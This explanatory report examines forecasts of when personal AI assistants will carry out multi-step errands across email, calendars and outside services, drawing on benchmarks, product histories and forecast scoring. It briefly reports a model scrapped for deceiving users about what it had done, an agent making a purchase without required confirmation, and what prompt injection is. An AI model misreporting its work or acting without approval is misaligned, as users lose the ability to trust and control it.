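# Forecasting when personal assistants will handle multi-step tasks across email, calendars and outside services

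## What counts as handling a multi-step task across email, calendars and outside services?

A software personal assistant is a product that acts for one person, using that person's data and accounts. Companies have sold products under that name for years, but most do rather little. Policy Horizons Canada, in *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025), noted that people mostly asked Siri and Alexa about the weather or local businesses. ChatGPT could turn a meal plan into an Instacart shopping list, but the user still had to buy the groceries.

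Forecasters usually mean an assistant that takes a request in ordinary words and carries it out using the inbox, the calendar and any outside services the job needs. Outside services are websites or apps run by other companies, such as restaurants, airlines or banks. In an example imagined by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, a user asks for dinner with a friend, and software compares the two calendars, reserves a table and orders the ride. The unit dated this only to "the future", so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

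A similar errand shows what the work involves. Suppose a user says: "Move Thursday's dinner with Ana to next week, somewhere we both like, and tell everyone." The assistant has to:

1. find the booking in the user's email, with its time, party size and cancellation terms;
2. read two calendars, the user's and Ana's, and pick out the evenings when both are free;
3. infer from old bookings, orders and messages what the two of them like to eat;
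4. ask about anything that it cannot infer, such as whether the user minds a late night before an early flight;
5. cancel the old table and book a new one;
6. pay a deposit if the new restaurant wants one;
7. notify the guests;
8. check that one booking exists, that the calendars agree with it and that the messages went out.

Some steps on the list require judgement. A careful assistant books the new table before cancelling the old one, so that the diners still have a reservation if the task fails halfway through. "Everyone" might mean the people on the original invitation, or it might include the babysitter. Finding "somewhere we both like" requires personalisation, which means making the choices this particular user would want, either by using the user's history or by asking.

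Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) built the closest laboratory equivalent of this errand, *MYPCBENCH*. It simulates the desktop of one fictional user, with 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events, 32 restaurant reservations and a booking site that offers 4,128 table slots over 31 dates. The records are linked, as a real person's are, so a food order produces a bank charge and a confirmation email. To create the 184 tasks, they reviewed 2,749 requests from users of OpenClaw, an existing personal agent, and excluded those that no simulation could host, such as phoning the user's mother. Waiting for Ana to reply is hard to simulate for much the same reason.

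### The agent loop

Older assistants mostly matched a command to a routine that a programmer had written. Newer ones run on agents, a term that people in the industry seldom define. The programmer Simon Willison had complained about this, but he found a usable definition at an Anthropic conference, where Anthropic's Hannah Moran said that "agents are models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

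Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write one turn of that loop as two short formulas:

aₜ ~ π(· | q, hₜ)

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = S(sₜ, aₜ)

Here q is the request and hₜ is the history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done up to step t. The model π uses both to pick an action aₜ, such as a click on "Change booking". The software S carries out the action, moves from state sₜ to a new state, and returns a new observation oₜ₊₁, typically a screenshot. The loop then repeats.

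This notation shows several of the errand's difficulties. The sign "~" means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different actions each time. The agent receives the observation o and never the state s, so a table may still look free on the page after another diner has taken it. The loop stops when the agent submits its work, whether or not the work is finished. In Jang and colleagues' set-up, a run ends when the agent declares the task done or failed, or after 100 calls to the model. Their software keeps a full text record of the agent's actions but only the 20 latest screenshots. The best model took an average of 46.5 steps per task, so errors accumulate, and a cancellation deadline that appeared early on could easily have dropped out of the saved screenshots by the time it mattered.

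### Connector or screen

An agent can act on a service in two ways. It can use a connector, which is a programmed link, or API, for reading or changing data without touching the service's screen. Or it can click and type on the screen as a person would, in which case it is called a computer-use agent. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a one-hour meeting to Google Calendar. An agent with a connector does this in a single call, while a computer-use agent must open the page, find the day, fill in the fields and press save.

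The connector is faster, and a company can set permissions on each of its functions separately. But it exists only where the company has built one, and it covers only the functions the company chose to expose. An assistant that uses the screen can reach nearly anything a person can see, but it needs more steps, breaks whenever somebody redesigns the page, and may press a button that deletes something. Zhang and colleagues judged screen agents less reliable than those that use connectors.

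That was in early 2025, and the ranking now looks doubtful. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 desktop tasks with identical goals, starting points and final checks, and varied only whether the agents worked through the screen or through programmed skills, which are commands that do the job of connectors. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best skills agent completed 48.2%, but took about three minutes per task, compared with seven and a half for the screen agent. Most of the shortfall came from gaps in the skills, which as first supplied could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the tests checked. Once the researchers had filled the gaps, success rose to 69.3%. They used the tests' own checks to find what was missing, so that figure is a ceiling that no product should be expected to reach out of the box. Aggarwal and Welleck found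 the two routes within four points of each other, but they used tasks like steering through a three-dimensional scene, which are quite different from booking a restaurant online.

For the dinner, a well-designed product would probably use connectors for the inbox and calendars, and operate the screen only when a restaurant offers no other option. Both methods leave it open to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email or web page to give the agent instructions that didn't come from its user.

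### Four milestones under one name

A prediction that assistants will "handle" multi-step tasks by a certain year could refer to a staged demonstration, a high test score, reliable completion in a product on sale, or regular use by many people. Forecasters often switch between these meanings, and evidence that would settle a prediction in one sense does little to settle it in the others.

A demonstration needs only one recorded success, and some forecasting questions require no more than that. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* was to resolve YES if the question's author, blindfolded and using only voice commands, could get an agent to log in and resolve that same question within 30 minutes. Another Manifold question, about automating the rebalancing of a Vanguard investment account, requires only a workflow that "succeeds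 at least once" by the end of 2026. One success proves that the task is possible but doesn't show how many attempts it took.

For a test score, the evidence is a published result on a fixed set of tasks, and the question's wording can be very exact. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, about a well-known computer-use test, specified which organisation's figure would count, which systems were eligible and how to treat a score exactly on the boundary between two brackets. It resolved at 70–80%.

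Forecasters still have to check which score they are reading. Strict completion is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement, while a partial score is the average share of requirements met, including those in unfinished tasks. The leaderboard of OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, lists both, and Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts the strict one. The two can differ widely. In the simulated desktop of Jang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a partial score of 81.8% and a strict completion rate of 55.4% on the same runs. An assistant that moved the dinner correctly but didn't tell Ana's brother would earn most of the partial credit, even though he would go to the wrong restaurant.

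Dependable unattended completion asks more of a product. The user may answer the assistant's questions and approve a payment, but does not watch it work or tidy up afterwards. An average score cannot establish this, for reasons that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out with some care. They borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering and ask about four properties:

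- consistency: whether the agent does the same thing when it runs the same task again;
- robustness: whether it copes with a rephrased request or a service that times out;
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety: how much harm it does when it goes wrong.

Their measure of consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task over repeated runs. Consider two assistants that both complete 80% of errands. One has an 80% chance on every errand, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The other always completes the same four out of five errands and always fails the fifth, so its consistency is 1. A user can learn what not to ask of the second assistant but has to check the first every time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the list for systems that act on the world, which matters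 here because an assistant that cancels the old table and then fails to get a new one needs some way to recover.

Showing that an assistant has reached this milestone therefore requires many repeated runs on real accounts and live services, with harmful failures counted separately. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, a computer-use agent, made a purchase without the confirmation it was supposed to get. Even if an assistant completes 300 independent errands without such a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%, and many people would still find a 1% rate of unapproved payments too high.

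Regular use depends on how many people hand over such errands, how often they do so, and whether they come back after the first try. State of AI Report's *Agentic commerce* page, which tracks shopping by agents, lists two developments to watch for: retailers disclosing how many checkouts agents complete, and purchases through ChatGPT growing from single items into full carts and repeat orders. Regular use could come before or after dependability, since people put up with plenty of software that they have to check and ignore some that works.

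Investor Rob Toews combined two of these milestones by forecasting that web agents would "go mainstream" in 2025 because they would finally work well enough. Manifold's *Web agents will go mainstream* turned this into a question to be resolved solely by Toews's judgment. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (2025), on the Radical Ventures blog, Toews marked the forecast wrong but credited web agents with plenty of progress that year. That progress might have been enough to satisfy a forecast about test scores.

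### How wording moves the date

The written rule that decides whether a forecast came true is its resolution criterion, or, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* puts it, "the small print explaining what counts". Its wording can change forecasts by decades, even when the forecasters are experts. Surveys of AI researchers have asked some respondents when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Yet in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the mean 50% date for occupations was 122 years away, much later than the date for tasks. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the mean 50% dates were about 70 years apart, although respondents to the occupations question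 were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Forecasts about dinner bookings, which are much nearer at hand, should not differ by 70 years, but they could still depend on the wording.

Questions about assistants show the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. For one Manifold question on autonomous consumer AI, the ability to buy something through a user's Amazon account would have met the requirement for control over a person's accounts. Manifold's *Will a frontier AI lab release a computer-use agent product by April?* required much more: a consumer product, out of beta, that worked through the screen on a broad range of sites. Anthropic already had a developer preview that operated a computer, but the rules excluded it by name. A commenter on a later copy of the Manifold page credits OpenAI's Operator with being first, but an earlier leak had described Operator as a research preview,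 which may not count as out of beta.

Even a detailed task description can leave it unclear whether an assistant has met it. In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could organise a child's birthday party for some 20 guests, including the invitations, replies, food and budget. She gave about 20% for a wedding for 100. By August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra judged the wedding clearly far off and the party "unclear". Two AI models that helped with the scoring gave different answers on the party: Fable's was that someone had probably done it without publicising it, and Sol's was that probably no one had. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer, but allowed that an agent might manage the party if its user put more effort into the set-up, and spent more on computing, than a child's party would justify.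 The original forecast had allowed a computing budget of roughly what a human organiser would charge, but had not specified how much effort the user could put in.

Here are two criteria for the dinner, both of which a journalist could fairly summarise as "AI can now rearrange your dinner plans".

> The **loose** version resolves YES if, by the closing date, anyone publishes a recording of an AI system moving a restaurant booking to another day and messaging at least one guest in response to a single request.

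> The **strict** question resolves YES if, by the closing date, an independent tester publishes results for an assistant that any adult in at least one country can buy and that its maker does not label a beta or preview. In the test, 100 users each make three such requests, using their own accounts and real restaurants. The assistant may ask questions and seek approval for payments, but nobody supervises or corrects it. A request succeeds only if the old booking is gone, the new one suits both calendars, both diners say they like the restaurant, every guest has the right details and the user's calendar matches. The assistant must succeed on at least 285 of the 300 requests, and must never spend money without approval or write to anyone outside the dinner.

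Somebody has very likely met the loose criterion already, because an agent fully completed 55.4% of the tasks in the simulation that Jang and colleagues built. The strict criterion requires 95%, with live restaurants and with guests who answer late or not at all. The agent's score is far below that, although Anthropic has since surpassed the model it used. The 95% threshold is a choice, and setting it at 90% or 99% would mean forecasting a different date. The strict criterion also requires someone to pay for testing on 300 dinners, and if nobody does, the question will resolve NO however good the assistants have become. A YES wouldn't show that people use these assistants. To measure use, the criterion would need another clause, perhaps that ten million people hand over an errand of this kind at least once a month.

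## How long have promised assistants taken to reach users?

Apple showed a personal assistant in a film 24 years before it sold one. In *Knowledge Navigator* (1987), a short film based on the ideas of John Sculley, then Apple's chief executive, a professor opens a folding tablet computer and a software assistant appears on the screen as a man in a bow tie. It reads out the professor's messages, goes through the day's appointments, finds research papers and calls a colleague. Apple had no such software, and the film gave no release date. The blogger Andy Baio later worked out from the professor's calendar and the age of a paper mentioned in the dialogue that the story takes place in September 2011. Apple announced Siri for the iPhone on 4 October 2011, about a month after the film's setting. The film was much less accurate about what the software would do, since the Siri of 2011 could send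 a text or add an appointment but could not keep up a conversation like the one in the film for long.

### Prototypes and human helpers, 1993 to 2018

Pattie Maes, at the MIT Media Lab, built working agents on a smaller scale. Maes and Robyn Kozierok described agents for mail and meetings in 1993, and Maes gave a fuller account in *Agents That Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). The mail agent watched a user file, forward and delete messages, and stored each situation with the action the user took. When a new message came in, the agent looked up the most similar cases, predicted what the user would do and gave the prediction a confidence score. The agent acted alone if the score was above a "do-it" threshold set by the user, and made a suggestion and waited if the score was between that and a lower "tell-me" threshold, also set by the user.

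If the user sets the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.9, the agent files a weekly newsletter without asking when its confidence is 0.97, suggests an answer to a meeting request at 0.7, and leaves a stranger's message alone at 0.3. Many assistants on sale in 2026 make a similar division between acting and asking, though they usually ask before every purchase, whatever the model's confidence. Maes's agents remained laboratory prototypes. They learned only actions that a user repeated often, in programs the researchers had given them access to, and in 1993 there was almost nothing on the web for them to book or buy.

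DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the next serious attempt. In 2003 it chose the research institute SRI International to lead CALO, a "cognitive assistant that learns and organizes", meant to help an office worker with mail, meetings and documents. Hundreds of researchers worked on it over about five years. In 2007 SRI spun off a company named Siri, which released an iPhone app in February 2010, about seven years after CALO began.

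The first Siri app could book a table through OpenTable, find cinema tickets or call a taxi, because its makers had linked it to dozens of web services. Apple bought the company two months later and rebuilt Siri for the iPhone 4S. The new version reached millions more people and could use the phone's own calendar, messages and reminders, but it had lost many of the outside services and so could run fewer errands. Restaurant bookings came back in 2012.

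Facebook tried to offer a capable assistant sooner by having people do what software couldn't. In August 2015 it began testing M with a few hundred users around San Francisco. M accepted almost any request typed into Messenger, such as booking a flight, sending flowers or arguing with the cable company. Software proposed answers, and human staff checked them, corrected them or did the job themselves. Facebook intended the software to learn from the staff and take over. Casey Newton, then at The Verge, reported in January 2018 that by one insider's estimate software never handled more than 30% of requests. Facebook closed M that month without opening it to the general public. The company said it had learned a lot about what people expect from an assistant, but cost alone seems enough to explain the closure, since M was free, most requests needed paid staff, and costs would have risen with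 every new user.

Google tried a narrower job than M's, making bookings by phone. On 8 May 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a system that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant and made appointments in a convincingly human voice. Owners of Google's Pixel phones in a few US cities could use it from that November, and by spring 2019 Google was extending it to most US states and other phones. Google told The New York Times in May 2019 that a human placed about 25% of the calls and stepped in on about 15% of those the software began, so software alone handled 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%. That is roughly double M's best share, but M had accepted nearly every kind of errand and Duplex handled only one. In the reporters' own trial, people made three of the four successful bookings.

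### Promises since 2023

Large language models removed the need to program each routine by hand, and the two companies with the best-known assistants promised to rebuild them. Amazon was first, demonstrating an Alexa that could hold a conversation on 20 September 2023 and saying that US customers would soon be able to try it. In February 2025 it was still preparing the launch of the assistant, now called Alexa+, which would also book tables through OpenTable, order cars from Uber and find repairers on the web. Early access began that March. The Washington Post reported that some features Amazon had demonstrated, including ordering takeaway through Grubhub in conversation, would not be ready at the start. Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the US in February 2026.

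On 10 June 2024, Apple demonstrated a version of Siri that would draw on the user's messages, mail and calendar, and act inside apps. In the demonstration, an Apple employee asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight in an email and checked its current arrival time. Apple advertised the feature with that year's iPhones. On 7 March 2025, it said the work was taking longer than expected and postponed the release to "the coming year". Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software, later said that the first version had worked, but not reliably enough to ship. In January 2026, 19 months after the demonstration, the new Siri was still unreleased, and Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help to power it.

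OpenAI had no old assistant to replace, and it sold products before they were finished. Operator went to US subscribers on the $200-a-month Pro plan on 23 January 2025, the day OpenAI announced it. Six months later OpenAI merged it with deep research, a tool for writing long reports, partly because many people had been giving Operator tasks better suited to deep research, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. The merged product, ChatGPT agent, began reaching Pro, Plus and Team subscribers on 17 July 2025, the day it was announced (MacRumors, 2025). It could plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, but it asked permission before doing anything consequential. An OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company had also trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking.

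No company had promised the product that did most to popularise the idea over the following winter. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the code for what became OpenClaw in November 2025. It ran on the user's own computer, took instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and could use any accounts its owner gave it access to, with few of the restrictions a large company would have imposed. On 12 January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, which works through files and connected services on a user's computer. It went first to subscribers on the expensive Max plan and, within days, to those paying $20 a month. Members of the team said they had built it in under two weeks, with Claude writing most of the code.

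Google's current assistant began in May 2026 as Gemini Spark. Google gave it first to a select group of testers, then to US subscribers to its top plan, AI Ultra (Technopolis News, *Google widens Gemini Tasks access on its new Hydrogen model*, 2026). Google renamed it Tasks in October (Steele, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, 2026) and had extended it to the cheaper Pro plan by the middle of that month. On 17 November, Google made Tasks free in six countries (Woodward, *Put Gemini to work for you*, 2026).

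That autumn, Meta released Muse in the US on 8 September, OpenAI introduced its always-on assistants, Dots, on 29 September, and Anthropic opened a waiting list for Claude Duet on 21 October.

### Have the lags shortened?

To make these histories comparable, the table below ends each one at general availability, the first month when any adult in at least one country could get the product without a waiting list, for no more than about $20 a month on top of the price of a device. A product can meet this definition even if it still needs approval at every step or often fails.

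| Promise | First shown or announced | General availability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's *Knowledge Navigator* | 1987 | October 2011, for simple spoken requests (Siri) | 24 years, for a small part of it |
| Maes's mail and meeting agents | 1993 | Never; research prototypes | – |
| DARPA's CALO | 2003 | February 2010 (the first Siri app) | About 7 years |
| Facebook M | August 2015 | Never; closed January 2018 | – |
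| Google Duplex | May 2018 | Spring 2019, in most US states | About 1 year |
| Conversational Alexa, later Alexa+ | September 2023 | February 2026, in the US | 28 months |
| Siri with personal context | June 2024 | Not released by January 2026 | At least 19 months |
| OpenAI Operator, later ChatGPT agent | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 months |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | January 2026, as a preview for Mac users | Days |
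| Gemini Spark, later Tasks | May 2026 | October 2026 for Pro subscribers; free in November | 5 to 6 months |
| Meta Muse | September 2026 | September 2026, in the US | None |
| OpenAI Dots | September 2026 | December 2026 | 2 months |

The lags have shortened a great deal. The table's five products announced from January 2025 onwards all reached ordinary buyers within about six months. Of the seven earlier promises, only Duplex came close to that.

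Some of the change, though, comes from what companies choose to announce. Apple's film advertised an idea that nobody knew how to build, while Meta announced Muse when people could already download it. Mark Zuckerberg had by then been talking about "personal superintelligence" for more than a year, so Muse also has a lag if we count from when he started. At its developer conference in May 2025, Google also promised an "Agent Mode" for the Gemini app that would carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Counting from that promise, free access took 18 months instead of six.

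The table also leaves out recent promises that have not yet been kept. A product announced in autumn 2026 appears only if it reached users quickly, and Duet is missing because it opened only to a waiting list. Other promises from the same months are still outstanding. OpenAI wants its agents to have more control over purchases eventually, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at the launch of Dots to expect a mass-market product for billions of people "someday". If either takes five years, the average lag for 2026 will be much longer than it now appears.

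Amazon and Apple had the same kind of technology available as OpenAI but still needed about two years. One likely reason is that they were replacing assistants that hundreds of millions of people already used for alarms and text messages. A new Alexa that set the wrong alarm one time in fifty would have been worse than the old one, whereas Operator's buyers knew they were paying for an experiment. A start-up's launch date may therefore be a poor guide to when the assistants built into most phones will do the same job.

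For the newest products, the last few months of delay seem to have had more to do with cost. Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that OpenAI limited Dots to Pro subscribers at first because it used so much computing power, and because a small release would show how people used it. OpenAI credited the wider release in December to gains in efficiency, and Google attributed its expansion to new models. Cost is a more predictable obstacle than those that stopped M or delayed Siri, since the cost of running a model of a given ability has tended to fall quickly.

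### What the leading products do in December 2026

Google, OpenAI and Meta each offer an assistant that can read mail, change a calendar, use websites and make payments. The feature descriptions below come from the companies, some through news reports.

| | Gemini Tasks | OpenAI Dots | Meta Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | 190 markets, not yet Europe | Worldwide, including Europe | US and Canada |
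| Price | Free | ChatGPT Plus or a dearer plan | Free for most uses |
| Mail and calendar | Uses the user's Google mail and calendar | Connects to mail and calendar apps | User decides whether it may only read mail or also send it |
| Bookings | Websites; phone calls in most US states | Websites | Websites, including travel booking |
| Payment | Google Pay | ChatGPT Wallet, US only | Single-use card numbers from Link |
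| Approval and limits | User can set a hard spending cap | User approves each purchase with a security check | Asks before sending email or buying |

Google's Gemini Tasks has the widest reach. On 3 December Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, reported its expansion from six countries to 184 more markets. Users switch the Gemini app from Chat to Task and type the errand. Google has also returned to phone calls, eight years after Duplex. In an example relayed by Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Google's Josh Woodward asked for an early Friday service for a family minivan. Gemini found the two nearest dealerships, called both at once, waited on hold, booked a slot and added it to the calendar in under five minutes. The software tells whoever answers that it is an AI, and businesses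 can opt out of the calls. Woodward is the executive in charge of the product, so his example is best read as a demonstration.

Many of these features are available only in some places. Gemini's calls work only in the US, and *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) lists five states where they don't work: Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Texting an errand to Gemini requires a US phone number. Rijo also reports that Google concedes the agent makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the user.

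OpenAI's version is available in more of the rich world but does less there. Each assistant, called a dot, has its own computer in the cloud and could connect to more than 4,000 apps at launch, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI added ChatGPT Plus subscribers everywhere and extended the service to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who buys a television that then drops in price by $300. The dot detects the price drop, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. ChatGPT also gained plugins for Apple's services in October. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT can now manage your iCloud Calendar and email* (2026) describes ChatGPT using details from an iCloud inbox to schedule and update calendar events, which is close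 to part of what Apple promised for Siri in 2024.

OpenAI keeps users most involved at the payment step. ChatGPT Wallet reached US Pro subscribers on 13 November and US Plus subscribers on 2 December. It gives the shop a payment token instead of the card number. The user still reviews the items, sees the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase, for example with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

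Muse asks more often, because it also stops before sending an email. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs separately from Muse on the same cloud machine. The Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user when it needs permission. Muse never sees the user's passwords or card details, and it keeps a log of everything it has done and plans to do. Meta mentions no spending cap in the announcement. A single-use card number protects the real card from a dishonest shop, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing at a price the user has carelessly approved.

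Anthropic has aimed Duet at professionals and small businesses. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Duet sends a short brief each morning on what matters most in the user's connected apps, messages the user during the day only when something needs attention, and checks with the user before acting on their behalf. A separate classifier screens each message for sensitive information. At launch, Duet was open only to US subscribers, through a waiting list.

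How much an assistant could do to arrange the dinner with Ana depends on where the user lives. A user in Chicago could ask Gemini to find the old booking in Gmail, look for a free evening, phone both restaurants and pay a deposit under a cap. In Minneapolis the user would have to make the calls unless both restaurants take bookings online. Gemini Tasks is not available in Berlin. A dot could read the mail and the calendar there and perhaps book a table on a website, but it could not pay the deposit through Wallet. In all three cities, the assistant can see Ana's free evenings only if she has shared a calendar.

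### What testers have found

Independent accounts from the autumn of 2026 are mostly favourable and deal mainly with email. In *How I'm Using AI Agents*, Caplan (2026) describes trying a dozen products. One of them, Hark, worked out a tricky itinerary and booked the tickets on what Caplan calls the clunky website of Amtrak, the US passenger railway. Another, Dots, flagged that an appointment mentioned in a buried email was missing from the calendar. It also gathered a batch of related emails into a document, which would have taken Caplan 45 minutes. Caplan found early agents most helpful with email, but described these as first impressions.

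Casey Newton, who had reported on the end of Facebook M and now runs the newsletter Platformer, briefly tried Dots at its launch. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Newton's dot turned down a radio appearance that clashed with another commitment, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped fill in a form for an insurance broker by finding the office lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Nine years earlier, one of M's human staff would have done that last job. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff had Muse find an important unanswered message. Muse drafted a reply, Ulanoff edited it, and Muse sent it.

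The testers' reports show that the products can do real errands in real accounts, which is more than the demonstrations of 1987 or 2024 established. They don't show how often the products fail, because each tester is one person who used a product with one set of accounts for days or weeks. All three write about technology for a living, so they are likely to phrase requests well and to notice mistakes that other people would miss. Caplan's link to Slashy, one of the recommended products, also includes a personal referral code.

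A tester who relies on the assistant's own report may also overrate it. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI said that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots launched with the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better behaved. In an assistant, such deception is worse than an ordinary error because a user who is told that a restaurant table is booked has no reason to check before arriving.

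### How many people use them, and for what

Meta has published the most about use. On its *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 21 October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half, and that about 25% of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports from internal data that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. About a quarter of weekly users therefore gave it no prompts, though they may have read a suggestion or opened a reminder. The internal figures probably date from before the earnings call, because otherwise more than half of weekly users would have been using Muse on any given day.

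Outside estimates are in the same range. *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, which estimated that US downloads passed 10 million within 40 days, a pace only 11 other apps had matched. It put seven-day retention at 30%, so about seven in ten people were no longer using the app a week after they got it. Zuckerberg called retention strong, at more than twice the initial level for Meta's social network Threads, and the two descriptions can both be fair. But Sensor Tower also estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October. Sign-ups during a campaign of that size are weak evidence of how many people will still be using Muse a year later.

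One possible threshold for regular use, suggested earlier for the dinner question, is ten million people handing over a multi-step errand at least once a month. Muse had that many accounts within weeks, and several products are growing at once, so the industry as a whole might already be near the threshold. We can't tell from the published numbers, because a prompt may be anything from a question about the weather to a request to arrange a week's travel.

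Shopping was the most common use of Muse. Zuckerberg said that more than a quarter of users "engaged in" it, with an average purchase above $200. That could include people who compared prices but bought nothing, so the number of buyers is unclear. After shopping, the most popular connectors were for personal productivity and for services such as email and calendar. Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts, told Meta that it had never seen so much activity through a connector. In July 2025 OpenAI had trained its agent to refuse all banking tasks, so people's willingness to use an agent for their finances, or at least companies' willingness to let them, changed quickly.

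Logs of requests to agents give a more detailed but older picture. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), Jeremy Yang of Harvard and colleagues at the search company Perplexity analysed requests to the agent in Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Productivity and workflow, together with learning and research, made up 57% of requests. Two narrower categories, online courses and shopping for goods, made up 22%. Some 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. Users tended to stay with the same kind of task in the short run but moved towards more intellectual work over time. They were early adopters who had installed a new browser, and the figures count their requests whether or not the agent completed them.

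Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) covers a different population, mainly developers who build on the company's models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Cancelling a booking, messaging guests and paying a deposit are hard to undo, so the steps that define a personal errand were still a tiny share of agents' actions in that sample in early 2026.

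Comparable figures for the other assistants do not seem to exist. The "hundreds of millions of people" in Google's announcement are those who could use Tasks, and the Gemini app's billion monthly users include people who only chat. OpenAI has said which subscribers can have a dot, but not how many use one regularly. No maker appears to have published the share of errands that ended the way the user intended, which is the figure a forecaster would most want.

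## How accurate have dated forecasts been?

Without that figure, we have to score forecasts against test results, product launches and rough signs of use. Few people have made forecasts about personal assistants that are precise enough to score. The forecasts discussed here were made between November 2023 and January 2026. A forecast counts as too early if the date it gave passed before the milestone was reached, and as too late if the milestone was reached before that date.

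### Test scores

In December 2024 the AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, began asking people to forecast the year ahead, and 421 answered. One question was about the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple jobs on a desktop computer, such as duplicating a slide. The best score at the time was 24.5%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, and the result was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the survey with its organisers. Epoch first reported the result as 66.3% and corrected it after publishing the analysis, which doubled the measured error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

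The median forecaster expected about three quarters of the actual rise (35.5 points out of 48.1). Errors on other tests went in both directions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. On Cybench, a set of problems from cybersecurity contests, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Forecasts for two other tests, in mathematics and machine-learning research, were almost exact. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 did slightly worse overall than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

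AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, made a bolder forecast for the same test. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. A footnote forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld in "mid 2025". OpenAI's Operator had scored 38%, and a typical skilled non-expert scored about 70%.

By mid-July the best OSWorld score was only 45.2%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), an online forum post, pointed out that this was a rise of 7 points, when the forecast required 27. OpenAI had just announced ChatGPT agent without giving an OSWorld score, which the post's writer took as a sign that it would also fall short of 65%. The writer guessed that reaching 65% would take six months from April instead of three, and that if the whole scenario slowed in proportion, its self-improving AI would arrive in 2029. An AI 2027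 co-author replied and mostly agreed, but explained that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August and doubted that six more weeks would change the picture.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 62% on 29 September. On 3 October, a system from the company Simular reached 70%, using GPT-5 and choosing the best of ten attempts at each task. That was six months to the day after AI 2027 appeared, as the critic had guessed. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), another forum author concluded that the forecast had come true weeks late, not months late.

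Commenters objected that the new scores came from OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test, while AI 2027 had referred to the original. An older Claude model had scored 28% on the original and about 36% on the repaired version, which suggested that the repairs had made the test easier. The post's author answered that Operator's score had fallen from 38% to 31%. One commenter estimated that the best system would have scored about 55.6% on the original, which would have left it still nine points below the forecast in October. The disagreement affects whether AI 2027 was accurate to the month, but either way agents improved a great deal that summer.

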